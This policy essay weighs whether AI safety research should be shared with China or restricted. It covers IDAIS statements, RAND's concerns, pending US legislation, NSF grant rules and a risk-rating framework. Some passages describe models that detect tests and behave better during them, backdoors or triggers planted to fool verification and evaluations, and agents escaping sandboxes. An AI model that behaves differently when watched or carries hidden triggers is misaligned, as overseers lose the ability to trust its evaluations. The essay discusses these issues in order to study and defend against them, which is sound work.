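The most prominent call for an exemption comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In Venice in September 2024, the participants asked governments to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area" for scholarly and technical work, separate from the contest over AI capabilities.

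IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that losing control of an advanced system, or its malicious use, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Economists call something a public good if no one can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A lower risk of global catastrophe is a public good in this sense, but a safety technique becomes one only when someone publishes it.

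### The argument from shared harm

The argument has four premises:

1. If a powerful AI system fails in one country, people in other countries may be hurt.
2. Rival states will build such systems whether or not anyone helps them to do it safely.
3. Safety research makes a failure less likely.
4. A country that withholds its findings gains little advantage and leaves its own people exposed to the rival's accidents.

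If all four are true, the leading country should share its findings out of self-interest, even with a rival it distrusts. The United States reasoned similarly when it shared the permissive action link.

The scientists at the fifth Dialogue, held in London in April 2026, give the most concrete account of how harm would cross borders. In their statement, published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (Tsinghua AIR 2026), they expect terrorists and criminals with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. An attacker with those abilities could shut down a power grid far from the country that built the AI model. The scientists also point out that releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is irreversible.

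They also give an economic reason. The Chernobyl accident "decimated the global nuclear industry", they write, and it still hurts civilian nuclear power even though modern reactors are much safer. An American AI company could likewise lose its customers because of a disaster caused by a Chinese company.

Many AI failures, however, harm only people in the country where they occur. If a hospital in Chengdu uses a system that misreads scans, patients in Ohio are no worse off. The argument for sharing is therefore strong for research on catastrophic accidents and misuse, but much weaker for research on ordinary reliability.

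The usual evidence that rivals will build powerful systems anyway is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite American controls on chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from 2025, adds that some Chinese models lacked the guardrails on weapons information that companies such as Anthropic prioritise. Someone who thinks tighter chip controls could still hold China back would reject the premise that rivals will build these systems anyway. The Venice signatories themselves hope it won't always be true, and want states eventually to agree on a regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

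The signatories also acknowledge that there is little safety knowledge to share. In Venice they wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control advanced AI. In London they called the safeguards on current models "fragile and routinely bypassed". If they are right, sharing today's methods with a rival would reduce the danger only somewhat, and discovering better methods together would reduce it more.

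*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 research agenda, claims that withholding safety research gains little, because "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur". Its first example of something worth sharing with competitors is a carefully defined risk threshold, a level of danger at which a developer has to act. If an American and a Chinese company agree on how much help with a cyberattack is too much, neither gets a better model from the agreement. The paper also lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It doesn't measure how much competitive advantage sharing any of these would give away.

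Sheehan, in a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, gives a different reason to expect little gain from secrecy. He thinks the American lead in tests and safeguards "is far from guaranteed", because Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power. Concordia AI, a research group that tracks AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports the figure in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column republished in The Korea Times.

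As Chinese safety research grows, secrecy and sharing both become less useful. If Chinese researchers would find a method on their own six months later, an American company that shares it gives up at most six months of advantage and gains at most six months of extra safety. The case for sharing is strongest for methods that rivals would take years to find, but a government would also most want to keep those methods secret.

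### Other arguments for sharing

One argument for sharing that doesn't depend on a foreign accident is that safety findings improve when outsiders can test them. The Venice signatories want international teams to develop and "stress-test" verification methods. A verification method is of little use to a state that hasn't examined it. If American chips reported how much computing a Chinese company had used to train a model, for example, Beijing would probably suspect a hidden channel to Washington until its own engineers had taken a chip apart.

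The argument is weaker for other safety work, because a company can get a good deal of outside testing without asking a rival state. The British researchers who jailbroke Fable 5, for example, came from an allied government and found weaknesses that its developer had missed.

Another argument is that secrecy slows safety work at home, because many of the researchers are foreign. Anthropic's foreign employees ran into this problem under the June 2026 order. But the figures for foreign-born staff at American laboratories cover all technical employees, so they don't show how many safety researchers a restriction would stop. A government could also solve the problem by exempting a laboratory's own staff, without sharing any research with China.

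Sharing may also build the contacts that later agreements need. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the Dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. He credits Pugwash with influencing treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded the institute that helped to host the Venice meeting, but the Pugwash conferences did win the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison supports regular meetings more than sharing unpublished research, since scientists can build trust by discussing risks in general terms.

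The Joint Verification Experiment is a closer precedent for technical work. The United States and the Soviet Union collaborated on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War, and Bucknall and colleagues write that this helped the two countries make progress on arms control agreements. They also mention a less successful collaboration between rival powers, the ITER fusion project, which is nine years behind schedule.

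### Who supports sharing, and what they ask for

Some supporters of sharing want companies to publish more, and others want governments or laboratories to work directly with their rivals.

*The Singapore Consensus* mostly calls for publication. It looks for information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely", which leaves the decision to the developers. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed, as did researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but all took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

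Even the London signatories, the most prominent advocates of sharing, do not want to share everything that safety researchers work with. They want researchers to release open-source tools for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model's training data, but they would limit the most dangerous biological data and AI capabilities to validated users until defences improve. They also want the United States, China and other leading countries to exchange warning signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which is closer to police cooperation than to research.

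Several of the same people have asked for direct collaboration. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua and a signatory of the Venice statement, spoke at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. He proposed that the two countries develop safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols together. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said, according to the transcript in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

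Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, suggested in Shanghai in July 2025 that safety institutes from many countries form a coalition to work out how to train AI to be benevolent. According to TMTPost, he would ideally keep this work separate from efforts to make AI more intelligent. His plan depends on that separation, which is hard when safety research also makes AI much more capable.

The Venice signatories proposed global funds for independent safety and verification research. The version that Gardels reproduces sets an eventual target of a third of AI research and development, while the copy in the AGORA database of AI policy documents gives only a "significant fraction". The money would pay for new research, and the signatories do not ask companies to share what they already know.

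The *International AI Safety Report 2026* endorses no particular policy, though people sometimes cite it in support of sharing because Bengio chairs it and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. Bengio's own view is clearer from the Dialogues and from the paper he wrote with Bucknall and colleagues. They argue that a state could share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval, provided that sharing lowers the overall global risk and reveals no sensitive commercial or security information.

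The heads of the large American laboratories have not gone as far. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Beijing by video that solving alignment "requires the best minds from around the world", as Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO Asks China For AI Rule Making* reports. He invited Chinese researchers to contribute but did not offer them OpenAI's methods. In February 2025 he spoke about working with China in general, saying that OpenAI would like to but that he was not sure Washington would allow it, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wants to "work with China"*.

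Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review essay quotes this warning and criticizes him for having become, by 2025, a staunch advocate of winning the race. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Zhipu AI's chief scientist also signed the Venice statement. The Dialogues therefore have supporters inside both American and Chinese companies, though the American supporters are mostly below the level of chief executive.

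### What Chinese officials say

China, the United States and other countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI "that has broad consensus as soon as possible", a remark collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A year later President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control".

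These are calls for common rules, and reading them as requests for technical methods takes some optimism. Scholars writing in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, note that Xi's speech contains his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI specifically, but they are not sure he meant what alignment researchers mean. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal took a wider view of human control, which included preserving human judgment and power. A government with that wider view might be less interested than the Dialogues' scientists in a method for detecting deceptive models.

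Xi paired his remark about human control with opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", as Thorbecke quotes him. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke concludes that Chinese officials fear "safety" will become a tool for restriction, as "national security" did with chips. She is interpreting public statements, but her reading is plausible, and the June order, which followed a report about a safety weakness, probably strengthened any such fear.

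Beijing's objection is less convincing because its own ministries proposed in October 2026 to license models partly on their "safety performance". Each government can now point out that the other uses safety as a reason to restrict exports.

Chinese suspicion that safety talks are a trap matters most for joint research. An American laboratory can publish a paper even if no one in Beijing trusts its motives. But Chinese officials who suspect a trap are unlikely to let their laboratories open models to American testers, whatever research the United States exempts from its restrictions.

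### The premises that most need evidence

Advocates of sharing have said much more about why accidents would cross borders than about whether a rival would use the research it received. Western writing on AI safety does reach China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* traces Chinese coverage of four influential essays and finds "urgent and credible" summaries, though they often left out competition between the United States and China. But those essays were about the future of AI, so a favorable reception doesn't show that Chinese companies would change how they train their models.

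The evidence on Chinese companies' practices is less encouraging. According to Concordia AI, only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. Some of the others may have run tests and kept the results private. Many evaluation methods are already public, so lack of access probably doesn't explain why these companies didn't report results. They may lack an incentive to do so, which publishing more American research would not change.

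The claim that withholding safety research gains little also needs evidence. RAND notes that discoveries in interpretability have in a few cases inspired more efficient AI designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of chips. If that happened often, a country that shared its safety research would partly undo its own export controls.

The case for sharing would be weakest if Chinese developers were found to ignore published safety methods unless the methods also improved performance. Sharing would then make a rival's systems more capable without making them much safer, and the argument that unsafe AI in one country can harm others would favor withholding the research.

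## The case for restricting safety research

RAND's commentary of January 2025, probably the most careful argument for caution, objects to sharing technical safety work because many of the methods that make AI safer can also make it more capable. It still accepts that unsafe Chinese AI is a problem for Americans too, treats the permissive action link as a success, and recommends that American and Chinese experts keep meeting.

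### How safety work becomes capability

Some safety methods can serve a rival's purposes without any change. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers use to train models on people's ratings. RLHF makes a model more honest if the raters reward honesty, but it also teaches a model to repeat Communist Party doctrine if they reward that.

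Nury Turkel, formerly of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, is also worried about censorship. In *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, he describes how DeepSeek's chatbot suppressed discussion of the Tiananmen Square massacre. He writes about export controls in general and repeats critics' warning that hostile states could use open AI research for surveillance and disinformation.

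The best reply is that DeepSeek was already censoring its chatbot in early 2025, so Chinese companies had methods that worked. RLHF is public, and new restrictions can't keep it from them. The argument therefore applies only to new methods that control a model much more reliably. It has some force there, because a method that stops users from talking a model into explaining how to make nerve gas would probably also stop them from talking it into explaining Tiananmen. The argument would be weaker if safeguards could work against dangerous requests but not political ones, but that seems unlikely, since the model is refusing a forbidden subject in both cases.

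A rival can also repurpose safety work. Suppose testers build 200 practice computer networks and a program that checks whether a model has broken into each one. Running a model on the networks once measures how dangerous it is. A rival could use the same networks to train a model to hack, by running it thousands of times and rewarding every successful break-in. RAND gives evaluations of hacking ability as its example of this problem.

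A government could avoid much of the danger by sharing how it runs a test and what score would worry it, while keeping the test itself secret. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects to exchange testing practices with China, and that exchange could work this way. Chinese companies can also build their own practice networks, so an American test would mainly save them labour. If models trained on borrowed tests hacked no better than models trained on home-made ones, this part of RAND's case would be weak.

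Safety research is hardest to police when its scientific insights also advance AI capabilities, as when interpretability research led to more efficient AI designs. A reviewer of the original paper probably would not have foreseen this. But RAND says only that it has happened "in a few cases" and does not estimate how much the designs helped. American developers can use the same discoveries, and if such cases are rare, restricting the whole field would give up a lot of safety knowledge for a small gain.

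RAND's point about seatbelts and brakes also applies to armies. If China trusted its AI more, it might become a stronger opponent, or it might put "marginally safer but still unreliable" systems into weapons and accidentally start a crisis. American officials withheld permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, from Pakistan for a similar reason. But the Chinese army can adopt AI without American help, and it would then be using unreliable systems. RAND's argument holds only if better safety methods change what Chinese commanders are willing to deploy, and its evidence for that comes from nuclear weapons, not AI.

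### Why RAND prefers to talk about procedures

RAND suggests discussing risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for special concern. American and Chinese officials could also share advice on how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting. When RAND wrote, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how to do it.

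RAND admits that even these talks could make a rival more confident about using AI. A bigger difficulty is that procedures depend on technical work. If two governments agree that no company should release a model above a certain level of hacking ability, they have to measure that ability in roughly the same way. They would soon be discussing evaluations, which RAND worries about sharing.

### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

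RAND grants that "there is truth" in the objection that Chinese researchers would find most of the same methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If AI systems took over much of the research and progress became four times as fast, a company six months ahead would have a lead equal to two years of progress at the old pace. Such a lead could be very useful to an army or an intelligence service.

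This is a good argument for protecting methods that make models more capable. It is weaker for safety methods, because the rival would also lack safeguards when an accident could do the most damage. RAND also assumed in January 2025 that the American safety field "quite clearly leads" the Chinese one, but Sheehan questioned that lead in 2026. Evidence that Chinese laboratories usually find withheld methods within weeks would undermine RAND's reply, but outsiders can't easily collect it because the American methods are secret.

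### Spying, free riding and false labels

Joint research could give a rival's spies access. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China in June 2026 that Beijing's campaign to acquire technology combines hacking and human spies with "academic collaboration, and commercial investments", according to *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. He called professors and academic researchers "fair targets". Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that other witnesses cautioned against broad measures aimed at China.

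The AI example raised at the hearing was distillation, with lawmakers citing reports that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on answers from Anthropic's models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the China committee that November, also found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". A ban on research ties would not stop distillation, because a company can do it through ordinary customer accounts without any joint papers.

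The Corson study found that universities were largely not to blame for the Soviet Union's gains, but this finding may not apply to China, whose research ties with the United States are much wider than the Soviet Union's ever were. A similar study of China that reached the same conclusion would seriously weaken Shedd's argument. His argument is also in tension with the one about lead time, because the better Chinese spies are, the less time an American laboratory gains by keeping a method secret.

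Collaborators could also tamper with the work. A visiting engineer might hide a flaw in a monitoring tool that both countries then rely on. The House report warns that Chinese models can behave in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and the same could be true of a safety tool. The danger comes mostly from joint development and access to computers. A laboratory that reads a Chinese paper and writes its own code takes much less risk.

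Another worry is that a rival will use published American safety research to move its own researchers off safety. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 100 researchers, and 20 of them work on safety because the government insists on a certain standard. If the American research saves them half of that work, the laboratory can meet the standard with ten people and move the other ten to making its models more capable. Its models would then become more capable faster without being any safer.

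The argument that American safety research frees up Chinese companies' safety staff for other work assumes that those companies aim for a fixed standard of safety. A company that wanted its models to be as safe as its budget allowed would use the American papers to make them safer still. A company that did almost no safety work would have almost no safety staff to reassign, so it is hard to argue both that Chinese companies neglect safety and that American research frees up their safety staff. The recent growth in Chinese safety papers is mild evidence against free riding, because Chinese researchers could already read much American safety work for free. But the number of papers might have grown faster if less American work had been available.

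An exemption would also encourage people to describe capability work as safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it easier to control and easier to sell, and a company can truthfully call the method alignment research.

A company with a valuable secret has little reason to abuse the existing exclusion for published information, because publishing the method would also give it to competitors. The worry is much more serious for an exemption that let companies send unpublished methods to a rival, because it would have to rely on its definition of safety research to prevent abuse.

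### What legislators and agencies have proposed

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the broadest restriction on 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's success made American technology shares fall sharply. In his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he warned that money and data flowing into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States".

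Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, and from transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to China. Individuals could be fined up to $1 million and companies up to $100 million. Offenders would also lose their federal grants and contracts.

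Hawley's bill makes no exception for safety research or published work. Commerce's rules allow the Boston researcher to send her draft to Beijing, but under the bill she could be fined for it. It is less clear whether she could post the paper on an open website, because the ban on transferring information covers only "direct" transfers. But the bill also bans exports of intellectual property that could contribute to AI capabilities, and it counts any copyrighted work as intellectual property. Read literally, that ban could cover nearly every research paper.

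Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object that the bill could hurt the American technical dominance Hawley wants to protect. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it, and wtfvote.us lists no action since. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks and Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, proposed a narrower measure, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026). Banks argued that the Chinese Communist Party "should not get a single dime" of American research funding, as quoted in LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Push Bill to Block China from Accessing American Research Funds* (2026). The act would stop researchers from using federal grants to collaborate with organisations on the government's restricted lists,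 or with people associated with them. Collaboration would include co-writing a paper, exchanging results and jointly supervising a student.

An agency head could waive the ban for a project that is essential to a "clearly defined scientific, public health, or national security purpose" and can't reasonably go ahead without the collaboration. A joint project on preventing AI accidents might qualify, but the agency would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 14 May, and there is no sign of a vote since.

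In December 2025, congressional negotiators dropped a harsher set of restrictions, the SAFE Research Act, which the House had put into its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. The act would have cut off federal research money to people who had worked with "foreign adversaries" in the previous five years, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). The American Physical Society and university groups opposed it, the American Institute of Physics reported. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against it, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

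The following year's defence bill is less drastic. The Senate version would extend an existing limit on using defence money for fundamental research with certain academic institutions, according to the section titles listed by Bill Sponsor. In late November 2026 the two chambers had not agreed on a final text, and the public argument was mostly about chips (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

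On 8 July 2026, without waiting for Congress, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that its grants could no longer support work with organisations on 12 restricted lists, according to Ohio State University. The NSF also barred a project's lead researchers from holding a post at a listed organisation or taking research money from one. The lists cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a *Science* article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. The NSF said its existing policies did not deal adequately with the risks, as the law firm Steptoe reported in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*.

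The NSF planned to apply its China entity ban during the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. In September, the University of Kentucky was still telling researchers that the policy was forthcoming. China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily* objected to the ban in *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026).

Concern about Chinese access to American research is bipartisan. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House China committee, said the Chinese army must not be able to weaponise American research, including "sensitive AI". His wording could allow other AI research to be shared, but he did not say whether safety research counts as sensitive.

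### Restricting publication or restricting contact

These proposals would restrict different things. Hawley's bill might cover published papers. The Banks bill and the NSF's policy restrict federally funded researchers from working with listed organisations, but would still let them publish on their own. RAND advises on engagement with China and does not call for limits on publication.

President Trump's position is closer to RAND's than to Hawley's. He does not want to share America's technological lead with China, but in September he agreed to talks and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that these steps may be close to the most cooperation the relationship allows. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

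The arguments about lead time and espionage support limits on unpublished work and on access to laboratories, but not on papers that are already online. The argument that safety research improves capabilities could justify restricting publication, but it applies even more strongly to research that aims to improve capabilities, so it would be backwards for a government to stop safety papers on these grounds while letting companies publish better training methods.

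Under the grant rules, an NSF-funded professor could publish an interpretability paper that scientists in China could read, but could not write it with a colleague at a listed Chinese university. The rule is defensible if people learn things by working together that they would not learn from the paper. Its supporters would still need to show that this matters for safety research in particular. Companies do much of that research with their own money, and the NSF's policy does not cover that work. An exemption written only into export law would not lift the policy's limits on university researchers.

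## The case for deciding area by area

The grant rules described above depend mostly on who the foreign partner is. A professor who wants to work with a listed Chinese university gets much the same answer whether the project is about watermarks for fake photographs or a model's knowledge of nerve agents. In an April 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues argue that the subject matters too. Existing guidance covers how to check a partner's identity and military links, and which lists of sanctions and controlled goods to check, but it gives researchers little help in judging how a particular kind of AI research could go wrong. The paper sets out four risks for that purpose and uses them to assess four areas of safety research.

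### Four ways cooperation could go wrong

Cooperation could advance the global frontier, making the best AI systems anywhere more capable. Safety and performance can improve together, or a safety method can make a system trustworthy enough for a new job. A state that wanted such gains for itself would object. Bucknall and colleagues add that the risk of advancing the frontier could also be a reason not to do the research even alone.

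Cooperation could also help the rival more than it helps the home country. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory together build a tool for finding faults in models, and only the American laboratory already had one nearly as good. The Chinese laboratory would then gain much more from the project. The rival might also gain from the computers and know-how that partners lend each other.

A third risk is that the work exposes sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know the grid in detail, and making that estimate jointly with a rival would show the rival where the grid is weak.

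Finally, a partner could use cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a deliberate secret weakness) in shared software or running a weapons project on computers lent for safety experiments.

### How the four areas compare

Verification does well on the first two risks because a check confirms something that a developer already claims. For example, proving how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't make the model more capable. One exception is model checking, a mathematical search through the states a system can reach, which could reveal properties that its developers didn't know about. Rivals can avoid most of this risk by agreeing in advance what they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed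 resolution.

The other two risks are a little higher for verification. Engineers who build a meter into an AI chip may need detailed knowledge of the chip's design, though some researchers are working on devices that don't depend on it. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees the locks and cameras. A rival could also plant a backdoor in the meter, so that a secret signal stops it from counting and the rival can break an agreement while appearing to keep it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, though they expect some backdoors to be much harder to spot than others.

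Protocols get the lowest rating on all four risks. They include companies' safety frameworks, common rules for reporting incidents, standards for protecting model weights, and joint reviews of the science. The parties write down what they already know and can leave out anything secret. The danger is mostly political, because states use standards bodies to help their own industries. World Trade Organization rules tell countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors can use this rule to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China after pushing those standards through a UN agency. They consider such misuse the exception.

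Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments could also be used to train a model to hack. Bucknall and colleagues still think the gain in capabilities would be fairly small, since so much infrastructure already exists, and partners on a shared machine have some chance of noticing what the others are doing. They worry more about tampering, and about countries having to reveal details of the national systems they build on.

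Sharing evaluations can be risky, even though they measure a model and don't improve it. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw the best performance out of a model, and sharing these techniques gives others a way to make models better. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include the phrase in the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Tests for weapons knowledge require secret information from specialists, and joint testing may give a rival access to an unreleased model, though Bucknall and colleagues doubt that the rival could do much harm completely undetected.

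These are their ratings:

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

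No area is rated worse than "moderate", and Bucknall and colleagues say that governments need not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification and protocols are rated best because neither has to involve new knowledge about how to make a model powerful.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. For verification and protocols, Bucknall and colleagues assume that partners will avoid the dangerous topics. For evaluations, their "moderate" rating under sensitive information comes from tests of weapons knowledge and hacking, even though they note that partners could stick to subjects such as false or biased answers. Under the same assumption, evaluations would probably have been rated close to verification.

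The areas also cover very different things. Software for running tests counts as infrastructure, and most of it reveals no secrets. A meter built into a chip counts as verification but may require the knowledge of advanced chips that American export controls protect. An official who exempted "verification" and restricted "evaluations" could allow the release of chip designs while blocking a questionnaire about gender bias.

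### A worked example

The framework is more useful for a single project. Some models now detect tests and behave differently during them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the testing organisation Apollo Research. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

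Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco and one in Beijing build a test for this problem together. They write 300 pairs of bookkeeping tasks in which a model can finish sooner by deleting records that don't match. One task in each pair is obviously artificial, with round numbers and a company called Test Corp. The other looks like ordinary work, with messy invoices and misspelt names. If a model deletes records in 2% of the artificial tasks and 15% of the realistic ones, its good behaviour in ordinary tests is very weak evidence of how it will behave in real work.

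The test would hardly advance the global frontier, because measuring the difference doesn't make a model better at bookkeeping. The 300 tasks might help train models to do office work, but any AI company can write tasks like them.

It would probably not help the Chinese laboratory in particular either. The usual worry is elicitation, and here the laboratories would be looking for ways to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. A model that holds back only when it notices a test already works at full strength for customers, so the technique would mainly make the measurement more accurate. However, if a model also held back outside tests, the same technique might release abilities that its developer had never seen.

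The rating for sensitive information depends on the tasks. Invoices are harmless, although the most realistic ones would come from real customers' files, which neither laboratory should share. If the laboratories replaced the bookkeeping tasks with virology tasks, the rating would rise sharply.

The ways this test could go wrong need the most care. Each laboratory can run the test on its own model, so neither needs access to the other's. But either laboratory could put an unusual date format in the "realistic" invoices and train its model to behave well whenever it sees one. A laboratory could also spoil the test accidentally, by letting the shared tasks into its training data. Each side could guard against this by writing some tasks of its own and keeping them private. A list of the clues that reveal a test is a harder problem, because it helps testers remove the clues but would also help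 a dishonest developer teach them to a model.

On this reading, the project would score about as well as verification and better than evaluations in general. The project is attractive because each government would have a better idea of whether to believe the other side's safety results, a benefit the framework does not include.

### What the ratings leave out

Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperating in each area. This is a serious gap, because a ranking by risk alone favours subjects where the partners have little to teach each other. Protocols score best largely because they contain nothing new. A government that followed the table mechanically would share its incident forms and withhold a method that stopped models from deceiving people, even if the method would prevent far more harm than the forms.

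The ratings are also verbal judgements, and the paper does not define "minimal" or "moderate" or explain how to weigh one column against another. A single moderate risk of exposing how to make a nerve agent might matter more than all the other entries in its row, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. Two careful officials could fill in the same table differently, and the framework provides no way to decide which of them was right.

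Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that their list of four risks is complete, and they mostly leave out the risk that a conversation reveals how advanced a country's own AI is. Guest and Williams (2024) call this "unintended capabilities disclosure" in *Topics for track IIs*, written for the organisers of Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries. They judge whether a subject is safe to discuss by two risks: this one and proliferation, meaning that participants spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems.

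Even protocols look a little riskier under the disclosure test. If an American participant mentions that her company has begun testing its models for help with a certain weapon, the others may guess that the models have become good at it. If she says the company has suddenly tightened its security, they may guess that something more powerful is on the way. Guest and Williams still put developers' best practices among the safer subjects, provided that people avoid private details. But the other side learns much less from an incident report without those details.

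### Other attempts to sort the subjects

Guest and Williams cover more ground than Bucknall and colleagues and look inside technical safety research. They pick out three directions that seem unlikely to make a system more useful:

- Multi-agent safety keeps AI systems from causing trouble when they interact. It suits cooperation well, since the systems may belong to different countries. The 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets showed that even simple programs can do damage this way.
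- Power aversion stops a system from gathering money or influence that nobody asked it to gather. If anything, this makes the system less capable.
- Anomaly detection raises an alarm when a system behaves oddly, and false alarms may slow the system down.

These examples are evidence against the view that safety research nearly always helps capabilities. But Guest and Williams don't consider them typical, and they expect many technical safety insights to contribute at least somewhat to proliferation.

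They would also be more willing to share tests for evasive abilities, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, than tests for offensive ones, such as helping with a biological weapon. It is hard to see how a rival could use a model's ability to escape its own operators against another country. But they admit that tests of whether a model can replicate itself may help people build better autonomous agents in general.

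The distinction looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Kimmel's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, written shortly before the September 2026 summit, mentions AI agents "escaping their sandbox to hack other companies". Breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, takes much the same skill as breaking into a company's network, so testing for one ability partly tests for the other.

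Other lists measure different things and rank the areas differently. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. It codes 430 passages from 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. The overlap was strong on reliability and on telling users how a system works, moderate on interpretability, evaluations and adversarial testing, and weak on risk assessments. Risk management may therefore seem a safe subject to start with but could still be hard to agree on.

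The study is now dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis in mid-2024 and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch. President Biden's order on AI, which has since been revoked, was a prominent source. A companion report, Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, leaves out subjects that seem too sensitive, so it can't help with the hard cases.

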